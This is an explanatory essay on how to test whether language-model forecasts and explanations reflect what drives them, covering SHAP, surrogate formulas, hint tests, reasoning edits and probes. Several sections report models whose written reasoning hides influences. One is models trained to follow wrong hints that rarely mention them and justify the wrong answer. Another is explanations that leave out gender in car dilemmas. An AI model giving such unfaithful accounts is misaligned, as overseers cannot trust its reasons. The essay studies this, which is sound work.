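Adding information to a prompt is a bigger change than rewording the question. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 yes-or-no questions about events in 2025, with 25 questions on each of six topics. The models answered first without any news and then with up to ten news snippets per question, all from before the question's creation date. The table shows how many answers were correct without and with the news.

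| Model | All 150 questions | Finance (25) | Entertainment (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94 → 99 | 14 → 15 | 13 → 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95 → 92 | 11 → 14 | 17 → 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 → 88 | 12 → 13 | 17 → 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 → 94 | 10 → 17 | 16 → 11 |

News helped all four models on finance and harmed three of them on entertainment. With only 25 questions per topic, some of these differences are probably due to chance. GPT-5, the newest of the four, did at least as well with the news as without it on every topic, so the harm may be mostly a weakness of older models.

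The study also reports Brier scores, but these are hard to trust. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news but scored 0.40. If it had always given its chosen answer a probability of at least 50%, the score could not have been above 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The model had to give a yes or no and a confidence level, so the scoring may have treated confidence in "no" as the probability of "yes".

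Some of the errors are easy to follow. One question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, the model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications that month, and correctly answered yes. The news search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and with these added, the model answered no. Another question was whether a share index would pass a certain level, and headlines about record highs changed a correct "no" to a wrong "yes". Karkar and Chopra based these diagnoses partly on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the answer. They also added all the snippets at once, so their comparison can't show which one was responsible. Someone would have to remove the articles one at a time to find out.

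### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

Removing one thing at a time also has a drawback when inputs interact. Suppose a model gives these forecasts for a patient, depending on what the prompt mentions.

| The prompt mentions | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither smoking nor high blood pressure | 10% |
| Smoking only | 16% |
| High blood pressure only | 14% |
| Both | 27% |

Removing smoking from the full record lowers the forecast by 13 points, and removing blood pressure lowers it by 11. These drops add up to 24 points, but the two inputs together raised the forecast by only 17. Smoking adds 6 points alone and 13 when the patient also has high blood pressure. The extra 7 points depend on both inputs, so they disappear when either is removed, and adding the two drops counts them twice.

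SHAP values avoid this double counting. The SHAP value of an input is the average amount it adds to the forecast, over all the orders in which we could add the inputs. Here there are two orders:

- If smoking comes first, it adds 6 points and blood pressure then adds 11.
- If blood pressure comes first, it adds 4 points and smoking then adds 13.

The SHAP value is (6 + 13) / 2 = 9.5 points for smoking and (11 + 4) / 2 = 7.5 points for blood pressure. They add up to 17 because the method splits the 7 shared points equally. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, and it works in principle for any model that turns inputs into a number. SHAP values can also be compared with a model's own explanation of its prediction.

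SHAP is awkward to apply directly to a language model because we have to decide what it means for an input to be absent. Leaving smoking out of a prompt isn't the same as saying the patient doesn't smoke, and the model may guess from the rest of the record. We could instead fill the gap with values from other patients, but this measures something slightly different and can give different SHAP values. Testing every combination of inputs also takes many runs. Twenty inputs have about a million (2²⁰) combinations, and each needs its own prompt, preferably run several times. In practice, people estimate SHAP values from a sample of combinations or first replace the model with something simpler.

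### A formula fitted to the replies

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) took the second route in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. Han had also led the 2024 study of GPT-4's heart-risk forecasts. A surrogate model is a simple formula that imitates a more complicated model's answers. To build one for each language model, the researchers simulated 20,000 patients by drawing random values for 20 risk factors, including age, sex, smoking, diabetes and cholesterol. They described each patient in a prompt and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten times each for the patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They then fitted a linear regression to each model's answers.

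The result is a list of weights like those in the first section's heart-risk formula, but these describe a language model's replies rather than patients' actual outcomes. Some are listed below, in percentage points of predicted risk.

| Difference between two patients | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has diabetes | +14.6 | +8.3 | +4.9 |
| Smokes now, compared with a non-smoker | +5.4 | +6.1 | +2.6 |
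| Is ten years older | +7.8 | +6.3 | +6.2 |
| Has a waist-hip ratio 0.1 higher | +0.04 | +0.39 | −0.03 |

Han and colleagues highlight the waist-hip ratio, an established risk factor. Its weight was nine times as large for Claude as for GPT-4, and for Gemini it was slightly negative, though not significantly different from zero. Yet a difference of 0.1, which is substantial for this ratio, moved even Claude's forecast by only 0.4 points. The disagreement over diabetes is far more important because it amounts to almost ten points between GPT-4 and Gemini, enough to change a patient's treatment.

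For a linear formula with independent inputs, each input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. GPT-4's weight for systolic blood pressure was 0.084 per unit, so a reading 20 units above average adds 0.084 × 20 ≈ 1.7 points. The researchers used SHAP this way to break down individual forecasts.

They also tested the formulas on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, of whom 6.4% had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. All three ranked people by risk slightly better than two standard medical scores did. On the C-index, a measure of ranking similar to the AUROC, they scored between 0.732 and 0.740, compared with about 0.726 for the ACC/AHA score and 0.720 for the Framingham score. Their estimates of absolute risk were less accurate. GPT-4's formula gave an average risk of 13.7%, more than twice the true rate.

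Another experiment tested for racial bias in the models' estimates of kidney function. Doctors use age, sex and blood creatinine to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. An equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, and its 2021 replacement dropped this adjustment as scientifically unfounded. Han and colleagues simulated patients described only by age, sex, creatinine and race, asked the three models for estimates, and fitted a formula of the same form as the 2009 equation. The factor for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

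If GPT-4's estimate for a white patient is 60, its typical estimate for an otherwise identical Black patient is 60 × 1.153, or about 69. Claude's would be about 74. A higher number means healthier kidneys, so the adjustment can hide kidney disease and delay treatment. Asking a model whether race affects kidney function would not have produced such a precise finding.

The GPT-4 version dates from 2023 and the other two models from 2024, so the numbers are weak evidence about today's models. But the method works with any model that can be prompted thousands of times.

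### How well the formula describes the model

The UK Biobank test doesn't show whether the formulas describe the models well. Han and colleagues argue that a surrogate that predicted poorly would be a failed approximation with irrelevant weights, but a perfect copy of a bad forecaster would also predict poorly. A formula could also predict heart attacks well while copying GPT-4 badly. For example, language models' replies tend to cluster at particular values, and the formulas smooth these clusters out. The researchers count this as an advantage, which it may be for replacing the model, but it is an error in a formula meant to explain the model.

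A better test is how closely the formulas matched the replies. They accounted for between 68% and 88% of the variation. Some of the rest may be random variation between runs, but some arises because the straight-line formula fails for people at low risk. For example, GPT-4's published weights give a ten-year risk of about −13% when applied to typical values for a healthy 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has a blood pressure of 115/75 and normal blood tests. GPT-4 presumably never replied with a negative risk.

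Interactions cause a similar problem. Suppose we fit a formula without interactions to the four forecasts in the smoking example, giving each the same weight. The formula adds 9.5 points for smoking and 7.5 for blood pressure, and predicts 25.25% for the patient with both, while the model's forecast was 27%. SHAP values calculated from the formula would explain the 25.25% but leave out the other 1.75 points of the model's forecast.

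Han and colleagues found a real interaction of this kind in their lung-function experiment because they fitted separate formulas for men and women. GPT-4's estimates of lung capacity were 0.162 litres lower for Black women than for white women, but only 0.013 litres lower for Black men than for white men. A single formula for both sexes would have given a gap of around 0.09 litres, which is wrong for both. The researchers acknowledge that failing to find a bias doesn't prove there is none.

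The weights also depend on which patients the researchers simulated. They drew each risk factor independently and made every category equally common, so about half of the simulated patients had diabetes and half had chronic kidney disease. In the UK Biobank, the figures were 4.5% and 1%. Weights averaged over such a sick population may not apply to an ordinary patient. Independent draws also produce some unlikely patients, such as diabetics with normal blood sugar.

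The effect of one fact also depends on which other facts are in the prompt. Being male added 6.2 points to GPT-4's forecast when prompts contained all 20 risk factors, and 13.5 points when they contained only the basic ones. GPT-4 must have responded differently to sex when it had less other information, because the researchers drew the risk factors independently, so sex could not have been standing in for a missing factor correlated with it. The effect of sex on GPT-4's forecasts can therefore be stated only for a given kind of prompt.

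Finally, the formula doesn't show how GPT-4 computed its replies. GPT-4's factor of 1.153 for Black patients is very close to the old equation's 1.159. GPT-4 may have carried out that equation with small errors, or it may have raised its estimates by roughly 15% because its training text often mentioned such an adjustment. Both would lead to nearly the same factor.

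## Do the reasons a model gives explain its number?

Suppose the patient runs no experiments and asks the model why it put her risk at 27%. The reply lists her smoking and high blood pressure. The model generated these reasons after the number, which is relevant to judging whether they explain it.

Written reasoning comes before the number, so a sentence such as "smoking roughly doubles her risk" can change the probabilities of the digits that follow. A self-explanation is an account the model gives when someone asks what its answer depended on. A self-explanation that comes after the number cannot have helped to produce that number, but it may still be accurate. For example, a doctor can see at a glance that a patient is seriously ill and correctly say afterwards that the patient's grey skin alarmed her.

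The reasons a model writes can therefore help to produce its number without correctly describing what the number depended on. For example, a model may work through a calculation and use every line of it, but not mention that it took the starting figure from a remark elsewhere in the prompt.

### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of faithfulness in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading features to prompts, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. The models then gave the suggested answer more often, but their written reasoning did not mention the suggestion.

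Later studies turned this into a rate. Researchers ask each question with and without the hint, keep the cases where the answer changed to the hinted one, and calculate

acknowledgement rate = cases where the reasoning mentions the hint's influence / cases where the answer changed to the hinted one.

If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those cases, the rate is 25%. *CRoS* (2026) used only wrong hints, and added them only to questions that the model answered correctly without one, to avoid counting the model's ordinary errors as effects of the hint. It also used open-ended questions, because a model can match the hinted answer by luck in a multiple-choice test.

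In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a hint test on two reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. Anthropic, whose researchers did the work, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also trained models with rewards for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose those answers in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often they justified the wrong answer instead.

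These rates are low, but Chua and Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than older kinds of model do.

Young tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so people who read only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

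The newest models pose a different problem for this test. Many of them ignore the hints, so their explanations have no influence to acknowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. In a summary of the work, Mayne and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such hints reliably, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

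Results were quite different in a medical study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), which gave 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's mentioned it in 51% of cases.

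The wording may account for much of the difference. A model can discount a professor's opinion, but a line labelled "Hint" looks like reliable information from whoever set the question, and a model trained to follow instructions might well accept it. Also, the 51% covers every explanation given after a wrong hint, including those where Claude rejected the hint, so it isn't an acknowledgement rate as defined above. In another of their tests, the same three models were hard to mislead. When all the worked examples in the prompt had the correct answer in position B, they wrongly chose B in only 1–2% of the test questions.

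The same method would work for a forecast. Suppose someone adds a line to the patient's record saying that the referring doctor guesses 40%, and over repeated runs the typical forecast rises from 27% to 33%. If the model's reasons still list only smoking and blood pressure, that is good evidence that they omit something that raised the forecast by six percentage points. The test would not show how often the model's reasons omit something important when nobody has planted a hint, and a model that did mention the doctor's guess might still misdescribe the other influences on its forecast.

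### Changing the reasoning

Researchers can test whether written reasoning helps to produce an answer by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a chat model of the time and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On one question, the model's answer clearly depended on its written calculation. The question said that 30% of an imaginary people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

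On other questions the reasoning made little difference to the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short at various points, including before the first sentence, and asked the model for an answer each time. Compared with no reasoning, the full reasoning changed the answer on more than 60% of algebra problems but less than 10% of school science questions.

They also checked two less obvious ways in which reasoning could mislead. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the extra text doesn't help only by giving the model more steps in which to compute. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which suggests that the exact phrasing wasn't carrying information that people can't see. On most tasks, larger models relied on their reasoning less than smaller ones did, presumably because they could answer more of the questions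 without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it.

A model's answer can stay the same while its confidence changes, so Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a finer measure. They took the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one, and calculated how much the gap shrank when they corrupted a step:

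confidence loss = (gap with clean reasoning − gap with corrupted reasoning) / |gap with clean reasoning| × 100%.

On school arithmetic, corrupting a step of the reasoning cut two small open models' confidence in the right answer by over 96%. Some of that drop may come from missing steps, because Ye and colleagues also deleted everything after the corrupted one. On logic puzzles, corrupting Gemma-2-9B's reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by 52.5%. The model solved 99% of these puzzles, so its accuracy gave no sign that the reasoning was unhelpful.

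Afolabi and colleagues tried something similar on their medical questions, and concluded that the models' reasoning often did not drive their answers. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps and supported each one with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out the words quoted for one step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

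This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers removed a clue from the question, not a step from the reasoning, and exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. For example, if a question describes a patient with silver hair, pale skin and recurrent infections, the syndrome is still recognisable without the mention of silver hair. The paper also argues that deletions helped more often than they harmed, because the share of wrong answers they corrected was larger than the share of right answers they spoiled. But each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

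Still, the study gives a good reason not to judge explanations by how they read. Five doctors and ten laypeople rated the models' replies to 30 real patients' questions. The doctors' ratings differed clearly between the three models, but the laypeople gave all three similarly good ratings. The ChatGPT replies that doctors considered more accurate and complete were the ones that laypeople found harder to understand.

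### Self-explanations and measured effects

A hint test looks for a single influence that the researchers planted. Researchers can also ask a model about each ordinary input and compare its answers with SHAP values, which divide a forecast among its inputs. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* for four small open models and three financial questions: whether a company would go bankrupt, whether a borrower would repay a loan and whether a finance worker's licence would lapse.

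The models gave a probability for each case, and the researchers calculated SHAP values for 250 cases per question. They classed an input's effect as positive if the correlation between its values and its SHAP values was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. Separately, they gave the model only the input's name and asked whether its impact would be positive, neutral or negative. The three questions had 47 numerical inputs in total. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the direction calculated from the SHAP values.

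| Model | Asked for the direction only | Also asked for a brief explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 of 47 | 27 of 47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21 of 47 | 21 of 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 of 47 | 16 of 47 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11 of 47 | 14 of 47 |
| All four | 69 of 188 (37%) | 78 of 188 (41%) |

Random guessing among three options would be right 33% of the time, so the models' accounts were little better than chance. Disagreements were common even for the inputs with the largest effects. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models judged inputs by their names, so that a word like "profit" or "cash" suggested a positive effect regardless of how the model used the number.

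I would not read too much into this result. The researchers asked what impact an input would have on the task in general, and never asked a model to explain a particular forecast. The question was also ambiguous. A model might call higher profits "positive" because they are good for a company, even though they lower the probability of bankruptcy. The models also forecast poorly, with average scores from 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A model whose forecasts are close to noise has little consistent behaviour to describe.

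An earlier study by some of the same researchers points the other way, if anything. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) asked three small models for the probability that a borrower would repay a loan. They compared each model's explanation with its SHAP values in detail for two inputs. For the lender's own credit grade, all three explanations matched the SHAP values. All three explanations also described a high ratio of debt to income as making repayment less likely, which matched the SHAP values for Llama and Qwen but not for Gemma, whose forecasts a high ratio raised. According to the abstract, self-explanations "often fail to align" with the SHAP values, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from one mismatch.

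The Gemma case illustrates such a failure. A loan officer would agree with Gemma's explanation, but it was wrong about Gemma's own forecasts for heavily indebted borrowers.

### Does the explanation help an observer?

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues, who started from the idea that a faithful explanation should help us predict the model's answers in similar cases. If the explanation for a patient's result is that her age was decisive, we would expect a different answer for a similar but much younger patient. We can check by asking the model about the younger patient.

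The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will resign and whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. For each case, they looked for another that differed in at most two details, usually taking both from real records so that the combinations were plausible. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, acted as observers. Each observer was given both cases and the tested model's answer to the first, and predicted that model's answer to the second, once without the model's explanation and once with it.

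The measure is called normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The denominator is the largest possible gain in accuracy. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, so its NSG is 9.55 / 27.5 = 34.7%. An NSG of 100% would mean that the observers predicted perfectly with the explanations, 0% would mean that the explanations didn't help, and a negative value would mean that the explanations made the observers less accurate.

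| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Every model's explanations helped on average, though the benefit varied a lot with the subject. Average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas, where the explanations of several smaller models misled the observers more than they helped. Among the Qwen 3 models, whose full reasoning is public, the explanations written for the user helped the observers more than the full reasoning did, although they were less than a fifth as long. This may be because the model had to pick out what mattered, or because the observers got lost in the longer text.

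Any sensible remark about heart disease might help an observer, whether or not it describes what this particular model did. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. NSG fell for all five model families, including from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5, from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

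The drop is real but small. An explanation from another model family still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what the observers learned was probably common knowledge about the subject, or criteria that many models share. Mayne and colleagues mention two possible sources for the remaining few points. A model might have access to its own computation, or it might have learned in training what it tends to do, as people know their own habits without observing their brains.

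Some explanations were badly misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. The men died in both versions, but gender was missing from the explanations. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. These errors can't all be attributed to the explanations, because the observers might have been wrong without them too.

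These were all yes-or-no questions, but the same approach works for percentages if we measure the observer's error instead of its accuracy. Suppose an observer knows only that the model gave our patient 27% and has to guess the model's forecast for an otherwise identical non-smoker. It guesses 22%, then changes its guess to 16% after reading that smoking was a major factor. If the model's forecast is 14%, the explanation has cut the observer's error from 8 points to 2. A hospital could run this test on its own records, and would learn more from it than from asking doctors whether the explanations sound reasonable.

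OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests, so the results may not hold for models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, which Vivalt used for forecasting.

### Do better reasons go with better forecasts?

If a model's reasoning produced its forecasts, we might expect models that reason better to forecast better. Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TFRBench* on ten collections of time series, including electricity use, taxi trips and share prices. Models wrote out their reasoning and then forecast the series. Gemini 3 Pro, also one of the models tested, compared the reasoning with a reference text and scored it from 1 to 5 on its relevance to the subject, its forecast, its treatment of events and how well its argument matched its numbers. Models with higher scores had smaller forecast errors.

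The association is weak evidence of faithfulness because a more capable model may well do better at both tasks, even if its forecasts don't depend on its stated reasoning. Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge that general capability improves both scores.

The scoring method also creates part of the link between good reasoning and accurate forecasts. One of the four scores is for the correctness of the forecast, so models get credit for accuracy twice. The reference texts came from a system that knew about events during the forecast period, such as holidays and company results, and the researchers kept a text only if the forecast made from it beat a simple baseline. Good reasoning in this study therefore partly means reasoning that resembles a text chosen for its accurate forecast.

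An experiment in the same study is more informative because it compares forecasts made with and without reasoning. The error measure is below 1 when a forecast is more accurate than repeating the last cycle. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote out its reasoning before forecasting, its error fell from 1.037 to 0.834 on solar power and from 0.821 to 0.672 on sales of car parts, but rose from 0.715 to 1.114 on Amazon's share price. Ahamed and colleagues attribute this rise to "narrative bias", in which a model invents a story about the price and bases its forecast on it.

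So writing reasons does affect the numbers, for better or worse, but this doesn't show that the stated reasons were the ones that mattered. Asking for reasoning might improve solar power forecasts because the model makes more use of the seasonal pattern, even if the text is mostly about the weather. The lay summary of *TFRBench* presents the benchmark as a way to check whether an explanation was reliable. The benchmark can show whether an explanation resembles a good one and fits the numbers beside it, which is useful for catching nonsense. But testing faithfulness would require changing the claim about the weather and seeing whether the forecast changed.

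### Informative but incomplete

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different things. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate three properties that written reasoning can have:

- It is sufficient if someone who reads only the reasoning can tell what the answer will be.
- It is complete if, once we know the reasoning, the prompt tells us nothing more about the answer.
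- It is necessary if changing the reasoning would change the answer.

Reasoning can have one of these properties without the others. By altering a calculation, Lanham and colleagues showed that the reasoning about televisions was necessary. If a hint changes the answer but not the reasoning, the reasoning is incomplete.

Even reasoning that meets all three conditions can leave out something a patient would want to know. Suppose the referring doctor's guess of 40% leads the model to write "her risk is probably about 33%", without mentioning the guess, and the model then answers 33%. The reasoning is sufficient, since anyone can read the answer from it, and it may well be necessary. It is also complete by this definition, because the doctor's guess affected the answer only through the sentence about 33%.

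Some influences on a model's answer may never appear in its written reasoning. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched five small open models for internal features that were active both when the model answered directly and when it reasoned first. Removing these features made the answer less likely, so the answer depended on them, but the corresponding ideas did not always appear in the written reasoning.

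A self-explanation can therefore help predict how the model behaves even when it is far from complete. If the model's explanation lists smoking and blood pressure as factors that raised our patient's forecast, she can reasonably expect a lower number for a similar woman who doesn't smoke, and she can check by asking the model for that forecast. But the explanation doesn't rule out that six points of her own forecast came from a doctor's guess in the notes, and those six points may matter more to her than the smoking when she decides how far to trust the number.

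## Is the forecast settled before the model writes its reasons?

Suppose a model writes three paragraphs about a patient's smoking and blood pressure and then puts her risk at 27%. If it would have given 27% without them, the paragraphs did not produce the number, however sensible they are. Anyone who can make the model skip its reasoning can test this by comparing its answers with and without the paragraphs. Researchers who have the model's weights can also check whether the forecast is already present in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, before the reasoning begins.

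### How a probe works

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity from a larger model's activations. To build one that reads a yes-or-no answer, they run the language model on perhaps a few thousand prompts. For each prompt, they save the activations of one layer at one position, such as the last token of the prompt, and record the answer the model went on to give. They then fit the probe to most of these pairs, without changing the language model, and test it on the rest.

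*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual form:

prediction = g(W × h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W and b are the weights the probe learns, and g converts the result into an output such as a probability. Real layers have thousands of activations, but suppose a layer had only two, 0.8 and −0.3, and the probe learned the weights 2 and 1, with b = 0. The score is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.3) = 1.3, and the standard conversion, 1 / (1 + e^(−1.3)), gives a probability of 0.79.

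With so many weights, a probe can succeed by memorising its training examples. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a check that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They gave each word a random label and trained the probe to predict these labels in addition to the real ones. Because the random labels are meaningless, the probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. A score of 95% on the real labels is much more impressive if the probe scores 60% on the random ones than if it scores 95% on those too.

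### Information the model may not use

Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the activations contain the information. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) calls the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found in controlled tests that probes could recover a property with high accuracy even when the model did not need it for its task. If the patient's record includes her surname, a probe can probably recover it from the activations, though changing the surname might not change her forecast.

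A probe may also compute the forecast from information in the prompt, much of which the activations carry, rather than detect a forecast the model has already made. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) therefore argues for comparing a probe with simpler predictors that have only the prompt or the model's visible choice. In Sion's test, the task was to identify routes through a puzzle that the model had not taken. A probe succeeded on 2.0% of paired cases, while a predictor that used only the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

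To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers can alter its activations and see whether its answer changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with Gemma-2-9B, which they instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They broke its activations into thousands of recurring patterns, called features, then listed those that most affected a truth probe's reading and, separately, those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features only on the probe's list and 1% for 16 random ones.

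### Reading a number before its first digit

In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) asked whether a probe can read a number that a model is about to write. They gave Llama-2-7B series of measurements as text and saved the activations of its last eight layers at the end of the prompt, a total of 32,768 values. Llama-2 writes one digit per token, and where it ends the number determines whether the forecast is in the tens or the thousands. At the end of the prompt, it has not yet written the first digit and is still several tokens away from ending the number.

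The series followed formulas such as sine waves, usually with random noise added, and had between 3 and 40 values. For each series, the researchers collected one forecast from greedy decoding and 100 sampled forecasts. They trained separate probes to predict the greedy forecast, the mean of the samples, and the median of the samples.

Some series stayed between −1 and 1 and others ranged up to 10,000, and a probe trained to minimise squared error on all of them would concentrate on the largest numbers. So the researchers built the probe from two parts, one for the order of magnitude and one for the value after rescaling. For a forecast of 347, or 3.47 × 10², the first part should give 2 and the second 3.47. If no single magnitude is clearly the most likely, the probe takes the top three and combines the resulting forecasts, weighting each by the probability of its magnitude.

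The probes got the order of magnitude right over 90% of the time. On series between −1 and 1, the squared error in predicting Llama's mean forecast was 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the series and 0.087 for guessing its last value. The probe was typically off by about 0.08, compared with about 0.3 for the last value. The error for the greedy forecast was larger, at 0.015, perhaps because greedy decoding can pick an untypical number. Four other small models gave similar results. A simpler probe without the two parts had an error of 0.009 for the mean on the same activations, so a probe may miss information that the activations contain.

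Piskorz and colleagues also recovered the spread of the predictive distribution by training another probe to estimate seven of its quantiles, such as the value q that 95% of Llama's forecasts fall below. For that quantile, a sampled forecast y above q adds 0.95 × (y − q) to the probe's training loss, and one below q adds 0.05 × (q − y). The average loss is lowest when 95% of the forecasts are below q. On the artificial series, intervals that should have contained 90% of Llama's forecasts contained between 90.5% and 91.3%.

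These figures describe how well the probe predicts Llama. The probe also predicted the series itself almost as well as Llama did. Its squared error against the true next values was 0.0562, compared with 0.0555 for the mean of Llama's samples and 0.0717 for a Gaussian process. Reading the prompt and running the probe took 0.034 seconds, while generating a single forecast took 1.59 seconds.

The results were weaker on unfamiliar data. The researchers collected about 45,000 real series from 31 datasets, on subjects such as births and air passengers. When they trained the probe on some series from every dataset and tested it on others, its 90% intervals contained 88.5% of Llama's forecasts. That share fell to 82.1% on datasets left out of the probe's training, and to 67.7% when the probe had trained only on artificial series.

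Piskorz and colleagues conclude that much of the model's "reasoning" about the number happens while it processes the input, and that writing the digits mainly expresses the result. This is partly expected, because when a model writes no reasoning, the prompt and the weights fix the whole predictive distribution before the first digit, and only the random choice of tokens remains. The experiment also shows that a small probe can extract a good summary of that distribution in one step.

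The probe result doesn't show that Llama itself had computed the complete number by then. The probe trained on thousands of series, and the activations presumably contain the recent values, so it may have learned to do some of the forecasting. Guessing the average or the last value is easy to beat. A tougher comparison would be an equally large probe trained on the series themselves. The drop to 67.7% would be expected if the probe had partly learned the artificial formulas, although the researchers attribute it to the huge range of values in the real data, which is also plausible. They did not alter the activations to see whether Llama's forecasts changed.

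### Removing and adding news articles

Written reasoning makes the question harder, because the forecast can change as the model writes. In July 2026, researchers tested this on news forecasts using Silico, an AI research platform made by the interpretability company Goodfire. Most of the experiments used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model tuned for forecasting. The questions had short answers, such as the court where a hearing would take place, and the prompt usually included five news articles. The model wrote its reasoning, then its answer and an estimate of the probability that the answer was right.

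In the first experiment, the researchers took 354 questions and removed one article at a time from the prompt, running each version three times. In 460 of the 1,303 removals, the average stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original prompt. Overall, changes in the reasoning correlated only weakly with changes in the forecast (0.215).

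The 23% is a rough figure. The researchers measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and strings of characters, so replacing "likely" with "unlikely" would count as almost no change. An average of three runs can also move five points by chance, in which case the reasoning has no influence to reflect. Both problems would make the reasoning look less faithful than it is.

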